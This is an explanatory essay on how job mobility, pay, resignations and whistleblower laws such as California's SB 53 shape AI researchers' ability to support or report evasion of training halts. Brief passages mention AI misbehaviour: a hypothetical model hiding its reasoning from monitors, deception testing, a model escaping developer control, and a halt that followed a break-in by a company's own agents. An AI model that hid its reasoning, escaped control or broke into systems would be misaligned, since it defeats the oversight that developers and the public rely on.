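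Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming measured how non-compete clauses affect job changes in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). Michigan began enforcing these clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. The rate at which inventors there changed employers then fell by about 8% relative to states that still refused to enforce them. The effect was larger for inventors with firm-specific skills or a narrow technical specialty, which describes many AI researchers.

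A long non-compete would keep most DeepMind staff in Britain from joining a rival before a short halt ended. It would also stop someone who thought DeepMind reckless from moving to a more careful developer, though she could still leave the industry.

Visas have almost the opposite effect, because they make it easier for a foreign researcher to move to a rival that will sponsor her than to quit in protest. Many foreign engineers in America hold an H-1B visa, which allows them to work only for an employer that has filed a petition for them. If another company files a new petition, the worker can usually start there immediately. But someone who resigns without another job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

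Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie, in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), found that skilled workers on temporary visas changed employers about as often as similar Americans, but that the rate jumped once they gained permanent residence, so some had evidently been waiting to move. US data list H-1B approvals by employer but do not show how many researchers at AI developers currently depend on an H-1B visa, or whether those researchers speak up less than their colleagues.

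### Pay, vesting and where people go

Competition for researchers drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Curi. In June of that year, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people received such offers, but the offers showed everyone else at OpenAI that a rival might pay well to hire them.

By late 2026, unvested shares were a bigger obstacle to leaving, at least at Anthropic. If all its staff had left on the day of the listing, they would have forfeited about $26 million each on average, though most would have lost far less. High pay discourages protest resignations more than moves to competitors, because a rival can replace a researcher's unvested shares with a new award, while nobody compensates a researcher who leaves the industry in protest.

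Developers have made it easier for recruits to leave early. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff must wait six months before any shares vest. A recruit who objects to the work after three months can now leave and keep any shares that have vested. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of top researchers, along with the freedom to criticise rivals and debate AI policy online.

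The best public figures on staff movement predate most of these changes. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that Anthropic had kept 80% of staff over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Some of them probably wanted to work for a more careful company, but Anthropic was also growing fast, its shares were gaining value, and OpenAI had more engineers who could leave. A monthly count through the halts of 2026 would be much more useful, and someone could make one from career profiles.

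### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some OpenAI employees saw the donation as the company's leaders trying to block regulation, though Brockman said he made it in a personal capacity.

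Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports one employee's account of a tense meeting in May, at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the group. Lovely reported from internal Slack messages that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the subject for employees on 1 June. The post said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the group.

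Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. That group later credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's reversal.

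Brockman's message to staff is good evidence that their objections mattered, but he had other reasons to withdraw. The group had expected his money in the first quarter of 2026, and it had not arrived by the end of March, well before the May meeting. He said in an interview that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Its allies were also attracting bad publicity. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that a sister organisation ran a campaign offering influencers money to warn about Chinese AI, and paid a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. A politically minded donor might have withdrawn even if his staff had said nothing.

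It is not known whether anyone threatened to resign over the donation, so a fear of departures is inferred from how scarce these researchers are. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting state legislation, including a California bill on independent audits. The company attributes its policy positions mainly to how quickly its technology is advancing, and sources close to AI companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash.

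Brockman's concession was small, since he held back $25 million, a tiny part of his fortune, and could still donate later. Managers would give up much more by agreeing to a long halt, so staff would need a stronger threat to get one.

### Three kinds of departure

The seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started a rival company, which California law allowed them to do at once. Anthropic later gave other cautious researchers somewhere to go, including Jan Leike and John Schulman, but it also added a strong competitor to the race that worried its founders. If they had stayed, they might have restrained OpenAI or failed to influence it.

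Jacob Coxon left the industry altogether. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he had joined partly for its reputation on safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He resigned from Anthropic after four months. Staff there must work for six months before any shares vest, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, so he left with none. He still held OpenAI shares, and he risked lowering their value by accusing both companies of recklessness, which makes it harder to argue that he spoke for money.

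Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He was hopeful about agreements among American developers, but less so about avoiding a global race. He asked other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

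David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, announced in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October that he had resigned. He had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that OpenAI relied too much on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared, and that advanced AI needed precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

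Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports his demand that companies make more use of safety expertise from other fields. He also wants scientists to find ways, before companies build much more capable systems, to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. Both can be right, since a company can stop after each failure and still do too little to prevent the next one.

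Many departures are not clear protests over safety. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) warns against reading every exit from OpenAI as a revolt against Altman, since people also left because of illness, cancelled projects or new opportunities. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former operating chief, expressed confidence in the company when he left to found his own. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote when he quit early in 2026 that "the world is in peril", but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

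A person's known fears may not be the reason they quit. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote in September that he was worried AI would kill everyone. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that he quit the next month over Google's military work.

### Whether to leave or stay

People who defend leaving say it warns the public in a way an internal memo cannot. Matias (2026), who knows Robinson and admires his pragmatism, wrote that when such a person decides a problem is too endemic to solve from inside, "that is a day we need to notice and take action".

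Coxon's case supports this argument best. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times, and within days two other researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their own concerns public. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley were among the members of Congress who called for investigations, The Irish Times reported. But Coxon probably sped up a change that had already begun. The July breach had alarmed many people, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

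The next resignation may attract less attention. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that announcements like his had become "something of a cliché".

The main reply is that departures remove cautious people from company decision-making. Suppose six of the ten people who advise on a release usually favour delay. If three of the six resign in protest and the company replaces them from a pool in which 40% favour delay, the panel will have about four members who favour delay on average, which is no longer a majority. People outside the company may not know about this change.

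Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts his choice with Coxon's, since the two agreed about the danger but differed over whether to keep working. Hubinger can still influence Anthropic's research, but his staying also lends the company some credibility, which a critic would count against his choice.

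Whether a resignation strengthens or weakens safety depends partly on the person's job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure took nothing from Anthropic's safety teams and may have slowed its research very slightly. Robinson oversaw safety reports, and OpenAI needed someone else to do that work. The objection that resigning gives up influence over safety is therefore stronger against a safety specialist's resignation than against Coxon's. It is weaker if managers had already stopped listening to the person who left, since that person had little influence to lose.

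OpenAI's history gives the reply some support. Fortune (2024) reports that after Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May 2024, at least eight more researchers left, including Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, estimated in August that the number of staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Rosie Campbell, who left later that year, cited a shift in culture since key colleagues had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. This suggests that one departure can make the next more likely. Campbell also made the argument for leaving, that she could do more for safety from outside.

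Several of those researchers joined Anthropic, so the field kept their skills even though OpenAI lost them. Whether that made AI safer depends on which company needed them more. A researcher who leaves a safety team of three for one of 40 may cause the first team to fail and add little to the second.

There is almost no evidence about who replaces people who leave. Schulman took over much of Leike's work and left within three months. OpenAI lost at least five well-known safety staff between July and early October 2026, counting Robinson, Johannes Heidecke and the three researchers it dismissed, but no public record compares their views with those of their successors. Replacements may be more compliant, but they may also be just as worried, since the incidents that drove others out were public by the time they accepted the job.

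Researchers could use *Pacing the Frontier* to study whether cautious staff are more likely to leave AI developers. Each year, they could check how many of its named signatories still work at the same company, and compare their departure rate with that of colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. They could also survey new recruits anonymously, using the statement's wording, to see whether they are as cautious as the people leaving.

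## What whistleblower protections change

Many of the people who have criticised an AI developer by name had already left it, and at least one first had to refuse a contract that would have silenced him. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger through certain channels. They can make it safer for an employee to reveal that a manager or colleague is secretly working around a halt. They do not increase support for the halt, and they do not cover much of what AI staff have wanted to say.

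### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a release that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. According to Vox, which obtained the documents, the release also forbade them to mention the ban, and people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former staff from tender offers, so those who kept their equity might never have been able to sell it.

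Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he resigned in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. By his own account, it was about 85% of his family's wealth.

Vox published its first report on 17 May. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing this. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI that power. Within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage for the reversal and write that the law offered "scant protection".

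In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names. The signatories asked developers to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They wanted staff to be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wrote that companies should not punish someone for publishing confidential information about a risk if every other route had failed.

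The next month the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including unlisted companies, from impeding a person from contacting the commission about a possible breach of securities law. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over comparable agreements. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. No SEC penalty against OpenAI has become public.

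The complaint concerned the right to talk to officials, while Kokotajlo had risked his equity for the right to criticise OpenAI in public. American legislators have since done more to protect talking to officials than public criticism. A developer in California may no longer use a contract to stop its safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general, but the state's AI safety law does not stop it from paying a departing researcher not to criticise it to a newspaper.

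### Dangers that break no law

*A Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower law could not help its signatories because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Suppose tests show that a model hides its reasoning from the people who monitor it, and managers plan to release it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, a law that protects only reports of crimes does not protect an employee who tells an official about the tests.

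No single federal law covers private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Separate statutes protect reports about particular subjects, such as securities fraud or unsafe workplaces. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

Legislators can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. They can also make more of the dangerous conduct illegal. California's SB 53 does some of both. It requires large developers to follow their published safety plans, so staff can report a breach of a plan as a violation of law.

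### The rules in December 2026

SB 53 matters most in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California. The state's older Labor Code also protects employees who report breaches of any law. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois cover AI staff who work there. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a national rule, but it has not passed.

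| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, early injunction, legal fees |
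| **California, Labor Code 1102.5** | Any employee | A breach of local, state or federal rules | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Lawsuit, legal fees, civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| **EU directive with the AI Act** | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and some others | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in some circumstances | Set by each country, including compensation and interim relief |
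| **New York, Labor Law 740** | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| **Illinois Whistleblower Act** | Employees, including those on contract | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies, managers, board members | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages, legal fees |
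| **Federal bill (not law)** | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it must happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A researcher who expects a model to cause 20 deaths has no protection under this definition. The federal bill would protect her if managers failed to respond properly, because it sets no minimum number of victims.

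Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegality, and they describe New York as the exception. Illinois has also protected reports of danger to the public since it amended its act in January 2025. Britain also protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. This protection covers Google DeepMind's staff in Britain.

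These laws help only if a dismissed employee can show why she lost her job, and few employers put a retaliatory motive in writing. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues comment that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". Under SB 53 and the federal bill, the employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a financial whistleblower did not have to prove under the same test that the employer had meant to retaliate.

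Congress could also weaken the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on severe AI risks, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would override SB 53, but promised to revise that part after safety advocates objected, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the FRONTIER Act's two authors was working on a version that would override only less stringent state laws. SB 53's whistleblower rules are part of California's Labor Code, so they might survive a federal law that replaced only SB 53's duties on developers, depending on that law's wording.

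### The bill in the Senate

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. According to his office's press release, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

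In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains about a different measure. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which does not name an objector.

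If Congress does not pass the bill, on its own or as part of the defence bill, before its term ends on 3 January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so it could fare better then.

### Reporting a broken halt

Ines, a pretraining researcher in San Francisco, works for a large developer that has announced a six-week halt to pretraining. In the second week she notices colleagues have started a run under another project's name. She tells California's attorney general, and her manager fires her.

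SB 53's own whistleblower section probably does not cover her, because her job is to train models and not to manage the risk of safety incidents. The older Labor Code covers any employee, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law. Her protection therefore depends on how it promised the halt:

- **In its published safety plan.** Breaking the halt is then a violation of SB 53, and Ines has a strong case.
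- **In a public statement.** SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Ines has a good case if managers knew that the run was continuing, but a weaker one if they announced the halt honestly and a few engineers ignored it.
- **In a message to staff.** The company has probably broken no law, and Ines may have no protection.

A whistleblower's legal position can be stronger if the company has misled investors. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in the prospectus for its listing. If it had secretly continued pretraining, it might have misled the people who bought its shares, and federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. OpenAI has no listed shares, but the law also bars it from deceiving private investors and protects employees who report such deception to the SEC.

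The federal bill would help Ines even if the company had announced the halt only to its staff, provided she reasonably believed that managers had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. She could easily argue that she met this condition in a halt like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, which followed a break-in by its own agents. It would be harder to argue in a case like Anthropic's November delay, which no incident caused. Anyone whose worry is that the technology as a whole is moving too fast would have difficulty showing that the danger is specific.

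### Sharing records with an evaluator

Ravi tests models for deception at the same company. He believes managers have ignored a serious result, and he sends the records to a nonprofit evaluator without asking permission. Unlike Ines, he probably does the kind of work that SB 53 covers, and the danger may well be grave enough. But SB 53 does not protect him, because it covers disclosures to officials, managers and certain colleagues, not to a private evaluator.

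The other American laws in the table would not clearly help him either. The federal bill protects reports to another person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, and Ravi's lawyer could argue that this covers an auditor. The argument would be stronger for a firm the company had hired to find such faults than for METR, which takes no payment. It would fail for an evaluator with no role at the company. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so Ravi could lose his case if he broke a computer-misuse law to get the records.

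European law offers little more. The directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances, for instance when authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. A private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. Oddly, a worker in Paris might therefore be protected for publishing a document but not for showing it privately to an expert.

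Ravi could have gone to the attorney general. He could also have consulted a lawyer, since a 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. He chose the evaluator because its staff could understand the result, which was sensible but has no legal weight. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could face the same problem if they relied on these laws, although one of them says that talking to METR was his job. An employee whose manager has told her to work with an evaluator is not blowing the whistle, so she has to rely on her contract and the company's rules for protection.

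*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws that month, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators could protect people like Ravi by adding certified evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients.

### Calling a halt unnecessary

Karin, an engineer at the company, posts on social media that the halt is a waste of time, without revealing any secrets. None of the whistleblower laws in the table covers her, because she hasn't reported a danger or a breach of the law. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' politics. That might protect a post about whether Congress should order halts, but it is less likely to protect an attack on her own company's decision.

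Someone in America who publicly demanded a longer halt would be in the same position. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He kept his job because Anthropic tolerated the statement, though no whistleblower law required it to. Jacob Coxon did not have to rely on his employer's tolerance, because he resigned before he posted.

Karin would be protected if she had evidence that the company was lying about the halt. Suppose it announced a halt for safety when it had really run out of chips, and she told the attorney general. The announcement could be a misleading statement about the management of catastrophic risk, and the law would protect her report even though she opposes halts. According to the preamble to the European directive, a whistleblower's motives are irrelevant. An engineer who exposes a rival's secret training run out of ambition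 can therefore be fully protected, and selfless motives may not give any protection to one who takes an honest fear to a journalist.

### What protection can bring to light

In the earlier model of Lena's choice, whistleblower protection lowers the personal risk of making the reports it covers. It does not change how much she values the safety a halt brings or how much she expects her shares to lose. A new law could therefore make supporters of a halt, and honest opponents, more willing to report colleagues who were evading it, but it would not turn opponents into supporters.

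Even a modest effect on each person's willingness to report can matter, because a large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. Suppose 20 employees must know about a run that continues in secret. If each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 33%. If protection raises each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report rises to 88%. This assumes that they decide independently, but a close team might all keep quiet. A manager planning such a run can make the same calculation, so protection may deter some secret runs as well as expose them.

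Most resistance to a halt would probably be open and lawful, such as a manager asking for an exemption. Whistleblower laws don't give colleagues a useful way to report this kind of resistance, and they shouldn't, because the manager may be right.

### Evidence that people respond

Researchers have not tested whether legal protection makes AI staff report more. The closest evidence is *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (2021), a study of the fear of losing a job by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos. American states raise unemployment benefits at different times, and a higher benefit makes dismissal less costly to workers but should not make the workplace more dangerous. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos therefore compared complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator before and after benefits rose, using states without a similar rise as a baseline. Workers filed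 more complaints when benefits were higher.

The design is much better than a survey that asks people whether they would speak up, because the complaints were real. But a state that raises benefits may change other things at the same time, and workplace safety has established rules and a regulator that knows how to check them. The money also mattered more to those workers than it would to most AI researchers. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks, which would make little difference to someone with $400,000 in unvested shares.

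The study supports the claim that employees report more often when dismissal costs them less, but it did not test a law against retaliation. Benefits arrive within weeks, whereas a dismissed employee may wait years for a court to award back pay. The federal bill would let her seek a jury trial if the Labor Department has not decided her complaint within 180 days.

How much a whistleblower recovers can depend on whether the remedy covers unvested shares. Suppose Lena earns $300,000 a year, loses her job after making a report, and wins her case two years later. Another $3 million of her shares would have vested in that time. Double back pay on her salary comes to $1.2 million. If she recovers nothing for the shares, she is $2.4 million worse off than if she had kept quiet, ignoring anything she earned elsewhere. If the court counts the shares as pay and doubles them, she receives $7.2 million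 in total. The bill does not mention shares, but the other damages it provides for might cover them. A rule that shares keep vesting while a complaint is pending would do for AI staff roughly what unemployment benefits did for the workers in the study.

Rewards have a stronger record than protection alone. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. Health companies do much of their business with the government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. People might need a reward because exposing fraud can harm their careers. Of the whistleblowing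 employees named in the study's sources, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared parts of the country where court decisions had made rewards under the False Claims Act more or less attractive. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra cases were not mainly frivolous. In *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), Sen. Chuck Grassley's office credits the act with recovering about $85 billion since 1986. That figure does not show how many people would have come forward without a reward.

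Rewards of this kind would be hard to apply to AI safety. The federal bill offers none, as Legal 500 points out, and neither does SB 53. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. If California did the same, the largest reward for reporting a breach of SB 53 would be $300,000, because fines are capped at $1 million. Many AI employees would lose more than that in unvested shares. A warning that prevented an accident might lead to no fine, and so no reward. The study of stock options and accounting fraud discussed earlier also suggests companies may be able to give staff additional equity worth more than a reward.

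### Leaks, false alarms and candour

Whistleblowers might spread dangerous information, because records that prove a model is unsafe may also show how to misuse or steal it. The American laws limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and people inside the company, but not to the press. But the federal bill would allow a report to any of the 535 members of Congress, and not all of their offices are equipped to guard secrets that a foreign government would want. A better rule would send technical records to one agency with secure storage and let staff tell everyone else only that a problem exists. Adding private evaluators to the list would help people like Ravi but create more places where secrets could leak, which is a good reason to require certification first.

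Protection will also bring more mistaken reports. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of evaded halts each year, of which 8 are correct. A new law brings in 40 more, of which 4 are correct. The share of correct reports falls from 20% to 15%, but the regulator catches 12 evasions instead of 8, with ten extra investigations for each additional evasion it finds. This is probably worthwhile for halts, since investigators can check computing records fairly quickly to see whether a run took place. It is less clearly worthwhile for claims that a model is dangerous, which may take experts weeks to assess. The law provides some defence against careless or malicious reports, because it protects only those who reasonably believe what they report, and the European directive requires penalties for those who knowingly report falsehoods.

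The effect on candour inside companies is harder to judge. If any colleague might go to the attorney general, managers may write less down and keep the most worried staff out of meetings, and an engineer may hesitate to admit a mistake. A badly written law makes this worse. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that one federal law on financial whistleblowers protects only people who have reported to the SEC. That gives employees a reason to go to the SEC before telling their manager.

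SB 53 and the federal bill also cover internal reports, so staff are still protected if they raise a concern with their own company first. Most whistleblowers seem to prefer to do so. In some of the SEC's annual reports, about four in five of the insiders who won rewards had first raised the matter internally, though those who won no reward may have behaved differently. New York usually requires employees to try to tell their employer before they go to a public body. That could warn the people who are evading a halt, so the state makes an exception when the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

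SB 53 also requires large developers to give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and tell its directors about reports at least once a quarter, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress one. Staff will use the channel only if they trust its anonymity, which is hard to guarantee in a small team. Directors could check for this problem by comparing the number of reports from small and large teams, and by asking departing staff whether they had concerns they didn't report.
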